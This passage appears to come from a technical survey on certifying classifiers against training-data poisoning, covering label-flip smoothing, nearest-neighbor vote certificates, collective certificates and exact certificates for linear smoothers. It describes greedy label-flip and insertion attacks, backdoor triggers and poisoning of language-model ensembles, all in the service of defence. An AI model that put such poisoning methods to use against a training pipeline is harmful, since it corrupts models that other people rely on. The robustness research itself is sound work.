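| 0.1 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 9 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵⁴ | 13 |
| 0.0001 | 7 × 10⁻¹³⁴ | 16 |

As q shrinks further, the radius approaches 20. It takes 40 flips to bring this score down to ½, so the simple bound certifies at most half of the true robustness. The same limit applies to any learner. Suppose m well-chosen flips are enough to reverse a prediction. When q is tiny, the noise makes exactly those flips with probability about q^m, so the losing share is at least that large. To certify r flips, the simple bound requires a losing share of at most about ¼q^(2r), so r cannot exceed about m/2. The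 tight bound only requires the losing share to be at most ½q^r, so its certified radius could come close to m.

Standard computer arithmetic can't handle vote shares this close to 1. It keeps about 16 significant digits, so it rounds a share of 1 − 10⁻¹³⁴ to exactly 1, and the certificate formula then returns infinity. For Dogfish, certifying 100 flips at q = 0.0001 requires a losing share below about 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, which is too small for the standard format to store. Rosenfeld and colleagues used a software library that computes with as many digits as the user requests. Below q = 0.0001, the number of digits needed grew so fast that the search for t took too much computation, so they stopped there. Working with the logarithm of the losing share throughout would avoid the rounding.

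Heavy noise has a different drawback, which is that it shrinks the part of the score that depends on the labels. In the formula for the average noisy score, that part is multiplied by 1−2q, which is 0.05 at q = 0.475. The rest of the score is close to half the sum of the weights. If the weights for a test input add up to less than one, as they tend to under a strong ridge penalty, the classifier moves toward always returning class 0. This probably accounts for part of its apparent robustness on MNIST 1/7, where certified accuracy at q = 0.475 was 73% against a single flip and 64% against 2,000 flips, or 15% of the labels. The published table for this dataset lists no noise level below 0.3, so it doesn't show how many flips a very small q would have certified.

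### Attacking the certified classifier

Rosenfeld and colleagues also attacked their own defense to find out how much robustness the certificate misses. Because the score is a weighted sum of the labels, the attacker can lower it by flipping 1s with positive weights and 0s with negative weights. The attack flips these labels one at a time, starting with the largest weight in absolute value, until the prediction changes.

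They call this attack optimal against the true vote share but not necessarily against the algorithm, which uses a bound on that share. Another set of flips might loosen the Chernoff bound more. They doubt that such a set exists, and they suggest treating their attack's results as an approximate lower limit on robustness as well as an upper limit. Their caution is warranted for the size of the certificate, but the predicted class depends only on whether the average noisy score reaches ½. Each flip moves that average by 1−2q times the example's weight, so with λ held fixed, flipping the labels with the largest contributions first changes the prediction in the fewest possible flips.

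On MNIST 1/7, accuracy under this attack was less than 10 percentage points above the certified accuracy, and the gap narrowed as q decreased. Under attack, the certified classifier outperformed the undefended network by more than the certificates alone could show. Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to looseness in the Chernoff bound and expect the true robustness to be closer to the accuracy under attack. On Dogfish, where the attack succeeded about equally often at every noise level, they describe the match between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack as tight.

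Based on the argument about tiny noise, the Dogfish certificates seem less tight than this. At q = 0.0001, an image with a certified radius of 50 must withstand at least 100 flips, because the simple bound recovers at most half of the true radius. The classifier certified 71.5% of the test images against 50 flips, so at least 71.5% stay correct under 100. The certificate guarantees only 51.7% at 100 flips, about 20 points lower.

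The greedy attack finds the smallest number of label flips that changes a linear prediction, so a defender can certify the prediction by running the attack and counting the flips, without adding label noise. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) derives exact label-flip certificates for very wide neural networks. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* proves that the greedy count is exact for kernel regression, which includes ridge regression on fixed features.

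## The certificate already present in a nearest-neighbor vote

Counting the label flips in a greedy attack works for ridge regression because each training label has its own weight in the prediction. The count is even simpler for a nearest-neighbor classifier, where each training example has one vote or none. The resulting certificate also covers attackers who add, remove or rewrite examples.

These classifiers go back to a report that Evelyn Fix and J. L. Hodges wrote in 1951 for the US Air Force School of Aviation Medicine. Their only training step is storing the data. To classify an email, kNN finds the k stored emails closest to it and returns the most common label among them. rNN instead uses all stored emails within a distance r, so the number of votes varies from one email to the next. Because r is now a distance, e will denote the number of changes to the training data.

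### The theorem and its proof

Jia and colleagues showed that this vote comes with a certificate. Their theorem needs a fixed ranking of the classes that decides ties: if two classes have equally many votes, the higher-ranked one wins. Let a be the winning class, with s_a votes, and b the runner-up, with s_b. If several classes share second place, b is the highest-ranked of them. Then the prediction is still a after any poisoning of size up to

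⌈(s_a − s_b + 1[a ranked above b])/2⌉ − 1,

where the term 1[a ranked above b] equals 1 if a outranks b and 0 otherwise.

Apart from that term, this is the general rule for majority votes. The term matters only when the gap is even and the winner has the higher rank. It then adds one to the certified radius, so a vote of 14 to 6 survives four changes instead of three.

The poisoning size between two datasets is the smallest number of examples you would have to modify, add or remove to turn one into the other. Replacing one example with another counts as a single modification. If an attacker deletes three of 1,000 emails and inserts five others, the poisoning size is five, because three of the insertions can count as modifications of the deleted emails. The measure treats insertions and deletions alike, so the defender doesn't need to know which the attacker used.

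The proof follows a single change through the vote. In rNN, a modification can take one voter out of the neighborhood and put one in, while an insertion or a deletion does at most half of this. In kNN the number of voters stays at k, so a change can also affect an example the attacker never touched:

- If the attacker deletes a neighbor, the next closest example takes its place.
- If the attacker inserts an example close to the test input, it becomes a neighbor and the farthest neighbor drops out.
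- If the attacker modifies a neighbor, either the new version or the next closest example fills the vacant place. If the attacker moves a distant example close to the test input, the farthest neighbor drops out, as with an insertion.

In each case at most one voter leaves and at most one arrives. A single change therefore lowers s_a by at most one and raises the count of any other class by at most one, so after e changes a leads b by at least s_a − s_b − 2e. If e is within the theorem's limit, then 2e is smaller than s_a − s_b + 1[a ranked above b]. If b ranks higher, a still leads by at least one vote. If a ranks higher, its lead is at least zero, and a wins a tie.

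No third class c can overtake a either. If c has as many votes as b, it ranks below b, so the argument for b also applies to c. If c has fewer votes than b, it trails a by at least one more vote than b does, which is enough to make up for c winning a tie with a.

The argument does not depend on the distance measure, the number of classes or the size of the training set, as long as at least k examples remain. Once the classifier has counted the votes, computing the certificate takes one subtraction and one division, and the certificate holds with certainty.

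### Why ties need a fixed ranking

Suppose a filter describes each email only by its number of suspicious phrases. A new email contains four, and so do 30 training emails, 16 labeled "spam" and 14 labeled "legitimate". All 30 are equally close to the new email, but kNN with k = 21 uses only 21 of them, commonly chosen at random. The sample could contain anywhere from seven to 16 spam emails, so two runs on the same data can give different predictions. It then makes little sense to ask whether an attack would change the prediction.

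Jia and colleagues therefore rank the training examples and let the higher-ranked ones vote when distances are equal. The relative order of two clean examples must not depend on the poisoned ones. Some software shuffles the data with a fixed random seed and takes the first 21 of the tied examples. This gives the same result each time on the same data, but inserting one email can change the entire shuffle. In the example above, a different shuffle can replace nine of the 21 voters, so the proof fails at the step that assumes each change adds at most one new voter.

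Ranking the examples by a cryptographic hash avoids this problem. The defender computes a long, practically unique number from each example's features and label and sorts by these numbers. An example's number doesn't depend on the other examples, so inserting an email doesn't change the order of the rest. In their experiments, Jia and colleagues instead used each example's position in the dataset, and ranked the ten classes from 1 to 10.

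rNN has no ties among neighbors, because every example within the distance votes. It still needs the ranking of classes. If a test input has no neighbors at all, every class has zero votes, so the highest-ranked class wins with a certified radius of 0.

### Which attackers the number is exact for

If 21 neighbors vote 18 to 3 for spam, the theorem gives ⌈15/2⌉ − 1 = 7 when legitimate mail has the higher rank and ⌈16/2⌉ − 1 = 7 when spam does. An attacker can change the prediction by relabeling eight of the spam neighbors, which makes the vote 10 to 11, so 7 is exact for label flips.

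The certificate is also exact for an attacker who can replace whole examples. Gao and colleagues proved that the smallest number of replacements that defeats a correct kNN prediction is half the vote gap, rounded up, if a tie counts as a success for the attacker. The certified radius is one less. The attack in their proof changes only labels, so for a single nearest-neighbor prediction, an attacker who can already flip labels gains no advantage from also changing inputs.

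Insertions are weaker in rNN because a new example labeled "legitimate" adds one vote to that side and takes none from the other. After 14 insertions the vote is 18 to 17, the 15th produces a tie, and the 16th gives legitimate mail the majority. The true radius is 14 if legitimate mail has the higher rank and 15 if spam does, about twice what the theorem certifies. Deleting a spam example also closes the gap by one vote, so 14 deletions leave a vote of 4 to 3.

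In kNN an insertion also pushes out the farthest neighbor, so the result depends on the order of the neighbors. The attacker's best move is to insert copies of the test email labeled "legitimate". If the three dissenters are the nearest neighbors, each copy pushes out a spam vote and the gap shrinks by two. Seven insertions leave 11 to 10, and the eighth changes the prediction. If the three dissenters are the farthest neighbors, the first three copies only replace them, and the vote stays at 18 to 3. It takes another eight insertions to change the prediction, so the true radius is 10.

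Spam loses its majority when fewer than 11 of the original spam neighbors remain, and insertions push out the farthest neighbors first. So whatever the order of the neighbors, if the 11th closest spam email is in position p among the 21, the prediction survives 21 − p insertions. For a vote of 18 to 3, p is between 11 and 14, so the theorem's value is at most three too low.

### Deletions and the nearest k + n examples

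When an attacker deletes neighbors from kNN, the effect depends on the next-closest examples, which replace them. After n deletions, at least k of the original k + n closest examples remain, so all k voters must come from that group.

In *Verifying the Robustness of KNNs against Data-Poisoning Attacks*, Li, Wang and Wang (2022) base a check on this fact. To test whether a prediction survives n deletions, they take the k + n nearest examples, remove n that carry the winning label, and count the votes again. No other n deletions would hurt the winning class more, so if it still wins, no n deletions can change the prediction. If it loses, an attacker could change the prediction by deleting those n examples, so the test is exact when k is fixed.

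Li, Wang and Wang (2023) prove in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* that if n deletions can change a prediction, any larger number can too. A binary search therefore finds the smallest successful attack. For up to 180 deletions on MNIST, this takes eight checks instead of 180.

In the example with 21 neighbors, the prediction changes to legitimate once 11 of the neighbors are legitimate emails. The attacker has to delete spam until the 11th closest legitimate email becomes a neighbor. If that email is originally in position q, the prediction survives q − 22 deletions. Three of the 21 neighbors are already legitimate, so the attacker needs eight more. If the next eight closest emails are all legitimate, q is 29 and the radius is 7, the same as the theorem's. If instead one email in every seven is legitimate, as among the first 21, q is 77 and the prediction survives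 55 deletions.

The table collects the cases for a vote of 18 to 3, assuming legitimate mail wins ties.

| What the attacker may do | Classifier and surroundings | Changes the prediction survives |
|---|---|---|
| Flip labels or replace examples | kNN or rNN | 7 |
| Insert | kNN, dissenters nearest | 7 |
| Insert | kNN, dissenters farthest | 10 |
| Insert | rNN | 14 |
| Delete | kNN, next eight emails all legitimate | 7 |
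| Delete | kNN, one legitimate email in every seven | 55 |
| Delete | rNN | 14 |

Gao and colleagues measured the exact robustness of kNN on MNIST, using all 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. As the counts above predict, robustness to replacement and insertion grew almost in proportion to k, and robustness to deletion was much higher. An attacker who can replace or insert examples can defeat any kNN vote with little more than k/2 changes, but one who can only delete them must remove nearby examples of the correct digit until enough examples of other digits are among the k nearest neighbors.

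To guard against inserted examples, a defender needs the radius for deletions, so Li and colleagues ask whether removing up to n examples from the data the defender has could change the prediction. On CIFAR-10 with n = 150, the theorem of Jia and colleagues certified 10% of the test inputs. The 2022 method of Li and colleagues certified 36%, even though it also allowed for poisoned data affecting the choice of k, which the theorem takes as fixed. Both methods can only prove robustness, so the theorem missed robust predictions on at least 26% of the test inputs.

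The 2023 method settled every case, but a case counts as settled whether the method proves that no deletions change the prediction or finds some that do. Its 100% is therefore not a certified accuracy.

The theorem is weak here because its certificate cannot exceed about k/2. Certifying 150 deletions requires a gap of at least 300 votes, which is impossible with 21 neighbors. The check on the nearest k + n examples has no such limit, so a defender who worries only about inserted data can keep k small and still get a useful guarantee.

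All these numbers apply to an attacker who targets one prediction, for whom the best attack is easy to find. Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld proved in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* that computing an optimal attack on many predictions at once is NP-hard, even when k = 1 and the attacker inserts a single point. Joint certification is possible for rNN because it is difficult to attack many predictions together.

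### The number of voters

A vote among 21 neighbors can certify at most ten arbitrary changes. To certify hundreds, Jia and colleagues used k = 5,000 for both MNIST, with 60,000 training images, and CIFAR-10, with 50,000. For rNN, they used a distance of 4 on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10, whose images have more features.

They compared images by their histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) instead of their raw pixels, which improved certified accuracy. HOG, a technique from 2005, records the directions in which brightness changes in each small part of an image. They measured distance as the sum of the absolute differences between features (the ℓ1 distance). They preferred HOG to a pretrained model, which someone might have poisoned, because HOG is a fixed formula that learns nothing from data.

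They also tested k = 1,000 and k = 3,000. Smaller values of k gave higher accuracy on clean data, but certified accuracy fell faster as the number of changes grew. The theorem explains the faster fall. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 certifies only 499 changes, or 500 if the winner has the higher rank, so certified accuracy with k = 1,000 must be zero at 501 changes. The limit is 1,500 changes with k = 3,000 and 2,500 with k = 5,000.

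Distant neighbors reduce clean accuracy. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so with k = 5,000 a vote for the right class can be unanimous only if every image of that class is closer to the test image than any image of another class. This hardly ever happens with simple features, so many voters belong to other classes and some votes pick the wrong class. With k = 50,000, every test image gets 5,000 votes for each class, and the tie always goes to the highest-ranked class with a certified radius of 0.

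A class can be certified as the winner without a majority of the votes. To certify 500 changes with k = 5,000, the winner must lead every other class by at least 1,001 votes, or 1,000 if it has the higher rank. A class with 1,500 votes, or 30%, has a large enough lead if no other class has more than 499. In a task with ten classes, votes from distant neighbors reduce the lead less when they are spread evenly than when most go to one similar class, such as cats when the correct label is dog.

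For rNN, Jia and colleagues tried distances of 3, 3.5 and 4 on MNIST and 18, 20 and 22 on CIFAR-10 and found the same trade-off. A larger distance admits more voters, so the vote gaps can grow, but it also admits less relevant voters. The certified radius in rNN depends on how many training examples are near the test input. An unusual image with only two training examples within the chosen distance has a certified radius of at most 1, even if both have the same label, whereas kNN always uses k voters, however far away they are.

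Gao and colleagues saw the trade-off on MNIST too. Clean accuracy decreased slightly as k grew, and with a large k the classifier still labeled about 80% of the test images correctly when the attacker could replace 100 training examples separately for each image. They also compared kNN with logistic regression and several neural networks, using an attack that inserts copies of each test image with the second most likely label. The networks were more accurate on clean data, but kNN with a large k was more accurate under attack. This attack is close to the best possible against kNN, but a better one may exist against the networks, so the true difference could be larger. Dropout and a penalty on large weights, two standard ways to reduce overfitting, raised a network's clean accuracy without making it more robust.

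The theorem covers backdoor attacks without extension. A test image with a trigger on it is another test input, and its certificate guarantees that planting up to the certified number of poisoned examples does not change the prediction. Jia and colleagues put a white square in the bottom right corner of the test images, 5 by 5 pixels on MNIST and 10 by 10 on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy was about the same as without the square, because a classifier with clean training data usually ignores it. If a trigger covered so much of the image that even a clean classifier got it wrong, the certificate would still be valid, but for the wrong class.

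### Better features

With k fixed, the gap between the top two classes depends on how closely the features group images of the same class. Jia and colleagues tested this by replacing HOG with CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and assumed that CLIP itself was not poisoned. On CIFAR-10 with k = 5,000 and 500 poisoned examples (1% of the training set), the certified accuracy of kNN rose by 43.0 percentage points.

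The theorem and the value of k were the same in both cases, so all of the gain came from larger gaps. Better features also weaken the trade-off, because a large k reduces accuracy less when most of the 5,000 nearest images belong to the right class. rNN gained as well, with its distance adjusted to give clean accuracy similar to kNN's. Results with HOG are therefore a poor guide to how robust a nearest-neighbor classifier can be with modern features.

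A vote still discards much of the information in good features, as Wang, Zou and Jia (2024) argue in *FCert*. Each neighbor gets one vote, whether it is almost identical to the test input or barely among the k nearest. Suppose a filter has 11 training emails of each class, and a new email is at distance 1 from all the spam and distance 9 from all the legitimate mail. With k = 21, the vote is 11 to 10 and the certified radius is 0. With k = 11, the vote is 11 to 0 and the radius is 5, but a defender who doesn't know the right k in advance could easily choose a worse one.

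For each class, FCert sorts the distances from the test input to that class's examples, discards an equal number of the largest and the smallest, and averages the rest. It predicts the class with the smallest average. An attacker who controls a few examples can at most shift the average toward the remaining clean distances at one end of the list. In the spam example, discarding five distances at each end leaves only the middle one. Even if the attacker rewrites five emails in each class, the middle distance is still 1 for spam and 9 for legitimate mail, so the prediction stays the same.

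FCert is meant for tasks with only a few labeled examples, where a pretrained model supplies the features. With five examples per class, the winner of a nearest-neighbor vote has at most five votes, and the theorem certifies at most two changes in total. FCert can certify up to two changes in every class, provided the number of examples per class stays fixed. Wang and colleagues tested it with CLIP and with DINOv2, a similar model from Meta. They found it more robust than the nearest-neighbor certificate and about as accurate on clean data as the usual methods for such small datasets.

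## Certifying many predictions against one attack

A provider who runs one spam filter for all its users may mainly want to know how many messages a single attack could misdirect. The certified accuracies given so far are too pessimistic for this purpose because they assume a pointwise attacker, who may poison the training data differently for every test input. A collective attacker has to choose one poisoned dataset for all predictions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, argue that poisoning is collective by nature, because a model trains on one dataset and then makes all its predictions.

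Certifying each prediction separately can greatly understate accuracy under a single attack. Suppose a filter classifies 1,000 test emails correctly, and each prediction is decided by a 14-to-7 vote among its own 21 training emails. An attacker who may relabel four training emails can change any one of the predictions, so the certified accuracy at four flips is zero. But the predictions share no training emails, so the same four flips can change at most one of them, and accuracy under any single attack is at least 99.9%.

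A collective certificate proves that at least a certain number of predictions survive any one attack of a given size, but it doesn't identify which ones. *Run-Off Election* (2023) describes such methods as certifying the test accuracy without certifying any specific data point. The bidder whose rival wants to block one particular message still needs a pointwise certificate for that message.

### The joint certificate for radius neighbors

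Jia and colleagues derive a collective certificate, which they call joint certification, for rNN. It applies to a group of test inputs with different predicted classes. A training example has only one label, so removing it can take a vote from the winning class of at most one input in the group.

Suppose a mail program sorts messages into spam, newsletters and personal mail, and personal mail wins ties. The program puts one email into spam and another into newsletters, and in both votes personal mail is the runner-up, 10 votes behind. Each prediction has a pointwise certified radius of ⌈10/2⌉ − 1 = 4, so neither is certified against five poisoned examples.

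With five modifications, the attacker can remove five training emails and insert five others. At best, all five insertions count as votes for personal mail in both neighborhoods, which cuts each lead to five. To erase both remaining leads, the attacker would have to remove five spam emails near one message and five newsletters near the other. That takes ten removals and the attacker has only five, so at least one of the two predictions stays the same.

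With six modifications, the insertions cut each lead to four. The attacker then needs eight removals to change every prediction but has only six, so one prediction survives. With seven modifications, the leads shrink to three and six removals are enough, so no prediction is guaranteed to survive.

In general, let e be the number of changes, and let g be the lead s_a − s_b, plus one if the winning class outranks the runner-up. To change the prediction, the attacker must remove at least g − e neighbors of the winning class, or none if g is at most e. The theorem adds up these numbers for the group's correctly classified inputs, smallest first, stopping before the sum exceeds e. The number of inputs left over is the number of correct predictions sure to survive.

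The guarantee improves with the size of the group. The table extends the example to a program that has ten folders and puts nine emails into nine different ones. For each email, the chosen folder leads the tenth folder, which wins ties, by 10 votes.

| Poisoned examples | Certified one at a time | Sure to survive out of two emails | Sure to survive out of nine emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | all | 2 | 9 |
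| 5 | none | 1 | 8 |
| 6 | none | 1 | 8 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 7 |
| 8 | none | 0 | 5 |
| 9 | none | 0 | 0 |

No group, however large, gives a guarantee against ten changes here, because ten insertions could close every lead without any removals.

The bound can be loose because that last step counts every inserted example against every input in the group, although an inserted email has one label and one position. It can vote on both messages only if it lies within distance r of each. If the spam message and the newsletter are more than 2r apart, no email can do so, and each modification shifts the two leads by at most two votes in total. Changing both predictions then takes ten modifications, so at least one prediction stays the same after nine, while the theorem guarantees this only up to six. If some point does lie within r of both messages, the bound is exact, because seven modifications can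 change both predictions by inserting seven personal emails at that point and removing three emails from each neighborhood.

With only two classes, the assumption is always false, because an inserted email labeled "legitimate" counts against a prediction of "spam" but in favor of a prediction of "legitimate".

A group can contain only one input per predicted class, because two messages classified as spam may share neighbors, and removing one shared spam email would take a vote from both. Groups therefore have at most two members in a two-class spam filter and ten on MNIST. To cover a whole test set, Jia and colleagues divide it into groups and add up the guarantees. This allows the attacker a separate budget of e changes against each group, and MNIST's 10,000 test images require at least 1,000 groups. The certificate is therefore still much more cautious than necessary against an attacker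 who must use the same e changes for the whole test set.

The argument fails for kNN, where an inserted example pushes out the farthest neighbor. Five personal emails inserted near both messages could push five spam votes out of one neighborhood and five newsletter votes out of the other. This would erase both leads of 10 without removing any training examples, so the limit on removals no longer protects either prediction.

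### How to form the groups

The theorem holds for any division of the inputs into groups whose members all have different predicted classes, but some divisions give better guarantees. A random division wastes places on inputs that cannot be certified. If a spam message's lead is so small that insertions alone could overturn it, putting that message in a group excludes another spam message that might have been certified.

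Jia and colleagues therefore use a method called ISLAND ("isolation and division"). For a given e, it sets aside inputs that are misclassified even without an attack and inputs that already have a pointwise certificate. An attacker could cause any one of the remaining inputs to be misclassified, but perhaps not all of them at once. ISLAND forms a group by taking the remaining input with the largest lead from each predicted class, and repeats this until none are left.

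Grouping strong predictions together can preserve a guarantee that would be lost by pairing them with weak ones. Suppose an attacker may poison 100 examples, and two spam messages and two newsletters remain. In each class, one message leads personal mail by 160 votes (a strong prediction) and the other by 110 (a weak one). After 100 insertions, the attacker needs 60 removals to overturn a strong prediction and 10 to overturn a weak one. If the two strong predictions form a group, overturning both takes 120 removals, which exceeds the limit of 100, so at least one survives. If each strong prediction is grouped with a weak one, 70 removals overturn both predictions in a group, and the theorem guarantees nothing.

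On MNIST, joint certification raised the certified accuracy of rNN by 15.1 percentage points when the attacker could poison 1,000 training examples (1.7% of the data). ISLAND did better than random division. When rNN and kNN were set to have similar accuracy on clean data, rNN had higher certified accuracy against large attacks, which Jia and colleagues attribute to joint certification.

### How hard the best attack is to find

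The joint certificate takes the overlap between neighborhoods as given, and this overlap also makes the attacker's problem difficult. An inserted example can change a kNN prediction only if it is close enough to the test input to enter the vote. The useful positions for changing each target prediction form a ball around its test input, and the best place for a single insertion into a 1-nearest-neighbor classifier is a point that lies in the most balls.

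Vartanian and colleagues proved that finding a point in as many balls as possible is NP-hard by reducing a known hard problem to it, that of finding the largest set of nodes in a network with no two linked. They give every node and every link a ball. The balls of two linked nodes and of their link overlap in pairs, but no position lies in all three. They count each link's ball many times, so the best position always lies in every link's ball. The nodes whose balls contain that position then form a largest set with no two linked.

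The construction uses one feature per network point, so the hardness comes from data with many features. For a fixed number of features d, a 1995 method solves the problem in a number of steps that grows as the (d+1)th power of the number of points. This is impractical for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels.

The result also applies to defenders, because the exact worst-case accuracy of a kNN classifier under insertions is its accuracy under the best attack and is therefore just as hard to compute. The pointwise certificate avoids this difficulty because a single test input involves only one ball.

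Finding the best attack is NP-hard, but an attacker can settle for a good one. Vartanian and colleagues' greedy algorithm searches for the best position, inserts as many copies of a poisoned point there as are needed to win the vote, and repeats with the remaining budget. If every search finds the best position, the attack gets at least 63% of the best possible score for k = 1. For larger k, that guarantee is divided by k/2 rounded up, so it is below 6% for k = 21.

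With ten insertions, the attack changed more than half of 50 targeted predictions by a 1-nearest-neighbor classifier trained on 10,000 MNIST images. On small random datasets, the best single insertion won fewer than three of ten targets on average when the data had two features. It won all ten when the data had 32 features and the classifier used ordinary Euclidean distance. So for data with many features, counting an inserted example against every input in a group may be close to accurate.

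This suggests reducing the number of features as a defense. Vartanian and colleagues used principal component analysis to compress each MNIST image to 32 numbers. The attack became 26% less effective with one insertion and 12% less effective with 20, while the classifier's error rose only from 10.2% to 10.3%.

*Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who flips labels to spoil as many predictions as possible across a two-class test set. The algorithm randomly divides the space into clusters so that each test input has all k nearest neighbors in its own cluster with probability at least 1 − ε. It tries every possible set of flips within each cluster, then works out how best to distribute the attacker's flips among the clusters. On average, the resulting attack spoils at most εn fewer predictions than the best possible attack,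 where n is the number of test inputs.

In principle this also helps the defender, because no attack can spoil many more predictions than the one the algorithm finds. But the running time, though proportional to the size of the data, is doubly exponential in d + k/ε. For k = 5 and ε = 0.1, the bound on cluster size exceeds 2⁴⁰⁰ examples even with a single feature, so the bound on the running time has no practical value.

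### Collective certificates for other learners

Chen and colleagues derived a collective certificate for bagging, which trains many models on subsets of the data and takes their majority vote. They assume that an attacker who changes even one example in a model's subset controls that model completely. The same corrupted models vote on every test input, which restricts an attacker trying to change many predictions at once.

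Suppose three models, A, B and C, vote on three emails. A and B are right about the first email, A and C about the second, and B and C about the third. Each vote is 2 to 1, so no single prediction can be certified against one corrupted model. An attacker who corrupts A can change the two predictions that A had right, but not the third, where A voted against the majority. The same holds for B and C, so at least one of the three predictions stays correct whichever model is corrupted.

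For larger ensembles, Chen and colleagues write the attack as an integer program, which uses yes-or-no variables for which models to corrupt and maximizes the number of predictions that change. Solving the program exactly is NP-hard, so they also divide the test inputs into smaller sets, solve each separately, and add up the results, which gives a valid but weaker guarantee. With one input per set, this reduces to the pointwise certificate.

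With 20 models on a dataset of bank customers, the pointwise certificates' upper bound on the number of predictions that one inserted record could change was 401 of 10,000, and the collective certificate's was 282. For five inserted records, the bounds were 5,314 and 5,070. Chen and colleagues explain that an attacker who can insert more records has many more combinations of models to choose from, so one of them is likely to change most of the vulnerable predictions.

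On CIFAR-10 with 50 models and ten inserted images, the collective certificate raised the guaranteed accuracy from 47.1% to 51.1%. Reaching 51.1% required the division into smaller sets, since the undivided program reached only 48.5% within its time limit. The 4-point gain is much smaller than the 15.1 points for rNN, probably because every model votes on every test image, whereas in rNN a training example votes only on inputs near it.

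*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* applies the idea to batches of 100 prompts and an ensemble of 20 language models, each trained on a different part of the data. Against five poisoned examples, the collective certificate guaranteed that the first generated token (a word or piece of a word) would stay the same for a larger share of prompts, an increase of 1.4 to 9.2 percentage points depending on the language model.

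The gains were far larger against an attacker who wants a particular harmful token. Against nine poisoned examples, the share of protected prompts rose from 26.2% to 95.5% for ensembles of Google's Gemma2-2B. These figures need checking, because the program as printed lets the attacker corrupt only models that already vote for the harmful token, which would make almost any attack fail. If this is not just a misprint, the large gains are not valid guarantees.

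Label flips against a single trained model raise a similar difficulty. The greedy attack finds the best flips for one linear prediction, but these differ between test inputs, so an attack on many predictions has to compromise. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* encodes the changes to the data, every training step and the total test error in one program. With 100 training points, 40 test points and a linear model on nine features, the solver could identify the worst attack and prove it was the worst within an hour only for fewer than six flips. For larger attacks it still returned a valid upper bound on the damage. The result applies to one fixed starting point and one fixed order of the training data.

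*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* computes exact collective certificates for very wide networks, including networks that classify the nodes of a graph. One of its datasets is a two-class version of a citation network with 20 labeled nodes. When the attacker could flip four of those labels, the collective certificate guaranteed more than 40% of the predictions for each graph network compared, while pointwise certificates guaranteed none.

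Robustness also nearly stopped falling for a while as the attack grew. For two of the graph networks, going from one flip to two lowered the guaranteed share by 25.6 and 27.2 points, but going from four to five lowered it by only 0.8 points for both. The cause is unknown. With two classes, flips that push some predictions toward one class may also strengthen the predictions already in it, which would make it hard for a single attack to change both groups. The program needs three yes-or-no variables for each training label and one for each test node, which limits the method to small sets of labels.

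## When a certificate equals the true robustness

Unlike most certificates, which give only a lower bound, the certificates for wide networks at the end of the last section give the true number of flips that the predictions survive. Three easily confused terms describe how a certificate relates to the true robustness.

A certificate is sound if no attack within its radius changes the prediction. Every certificate must be sound, although one computed from sampled votes is sound only with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%.

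A certificate is black-box tight if no larger radius would be sound for every learner with the same vote share. The defender's own learner may withstand more flips than the certificate guarantees, but sometimes the two numbers are equal. For example, if a filter copies the label of the single nearest email, noise changes its prediction with probability q, so its vote share is 1 − q. The tight bound certifies no flips at that vote share, and flipping the nearest email's label does change the prediction.

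A certificate is exact if it equals the largest number of changes to the training data that a given prediction can withstand. Some attack succeeds with one more change, and computing the certificate usually produces that attack. Many papers call exact certificates complete and all others incomplete.

An exact certificate still depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. The kNN vote of 18 to 3 has an exact radius of 7 for label flips, but in an earlier example the same prediction survived 55 deletions.

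*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* gives a practical reason to prefer exact certificates. Loose certificates underestimate the robustness of some models more than others, so a model with a higher certified radius isn't necessarily more robust.

### Counting flips in a weighted sum

To get an exact certificate, the defender has to know how the labels enter the prediction. The easiest case is the linear smoother, a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that do not depend on the labels:

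score = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ.

With labels 0 and 1, the classifier returns class 1 if the score is at least ½. Several familiar methods have this form. In the table, a kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are.

| Classifier | Weight of a training example |
|---|---|
| kNN | 1/k for each of the k nearest examples, 0 for the rest |
| rNN | 1 divided by the number of neighbors for each neighbor, 0 for the rest |
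| Ridge regression on fixed features | its entry in X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹h(x)ᵀ |
| Kernel regression | its entry in (Q + λI)⁻¹q(x), where Q holds the kernel values between training examples and q(x) those between the test input and each training example |

The argument below gives an exact answer only if the defender fixes everything that determines the weights without looking at the labels. If the defender chooses k by cross-validation on possibly poisoned labels, or computes λ from the labels with a formula, as Rosenfeld and colleagues do in their experiments, an attack can change the weights.

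Suppose the classifier returns class 1. In any linear smoother, each flip changes the score by a fixed amount, whatever other labels the attacker flips, so the greedy attack on the linear classifier is also the best attack here. The defender sorts the flips by how much each one reduces the score, largest first, and counts how many it takes to bring the score below ½. The certified radius is one less than this count.

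Suppose a spam filter has seven training emails with these weights:

| Training emails | Weight of each | Label | Effect of flipping one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | spam | −0.30 |
| 4 | 0.14 | spam | −0.14 |
| 1 | 0.30 | legitimate | +0.30 |
| 1 | −0.16 | legitimate | −0.16 |

The score is 0.30 + 4 × 0.14 = 0.86, so the filter returns "spam". The largest reduction from one flip brings the score to 0.56, which is still "spam". The next largest comes from relabeling the last email as spam, because its weight is negative, as can happen in ridge regression. This second flip lowers the score to 0.40 and changes the prediction. An attacker therefore needs at least two flips, so the radius is exactly 1. An attacker who flipped only the four emails with weight 0.14 would need three.

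Flipping one label lowers the score by at most the largest absolute weight. The radius is therefore at least the amount by which the score exceeds ½, divided by that weight and rounded down. A classifier that spreads its weight evenly over many examples is more robust than one with the same score that relies on a few. This helps explain why the ridge penalty added so many certified flips on the handwritten ones and sevens.

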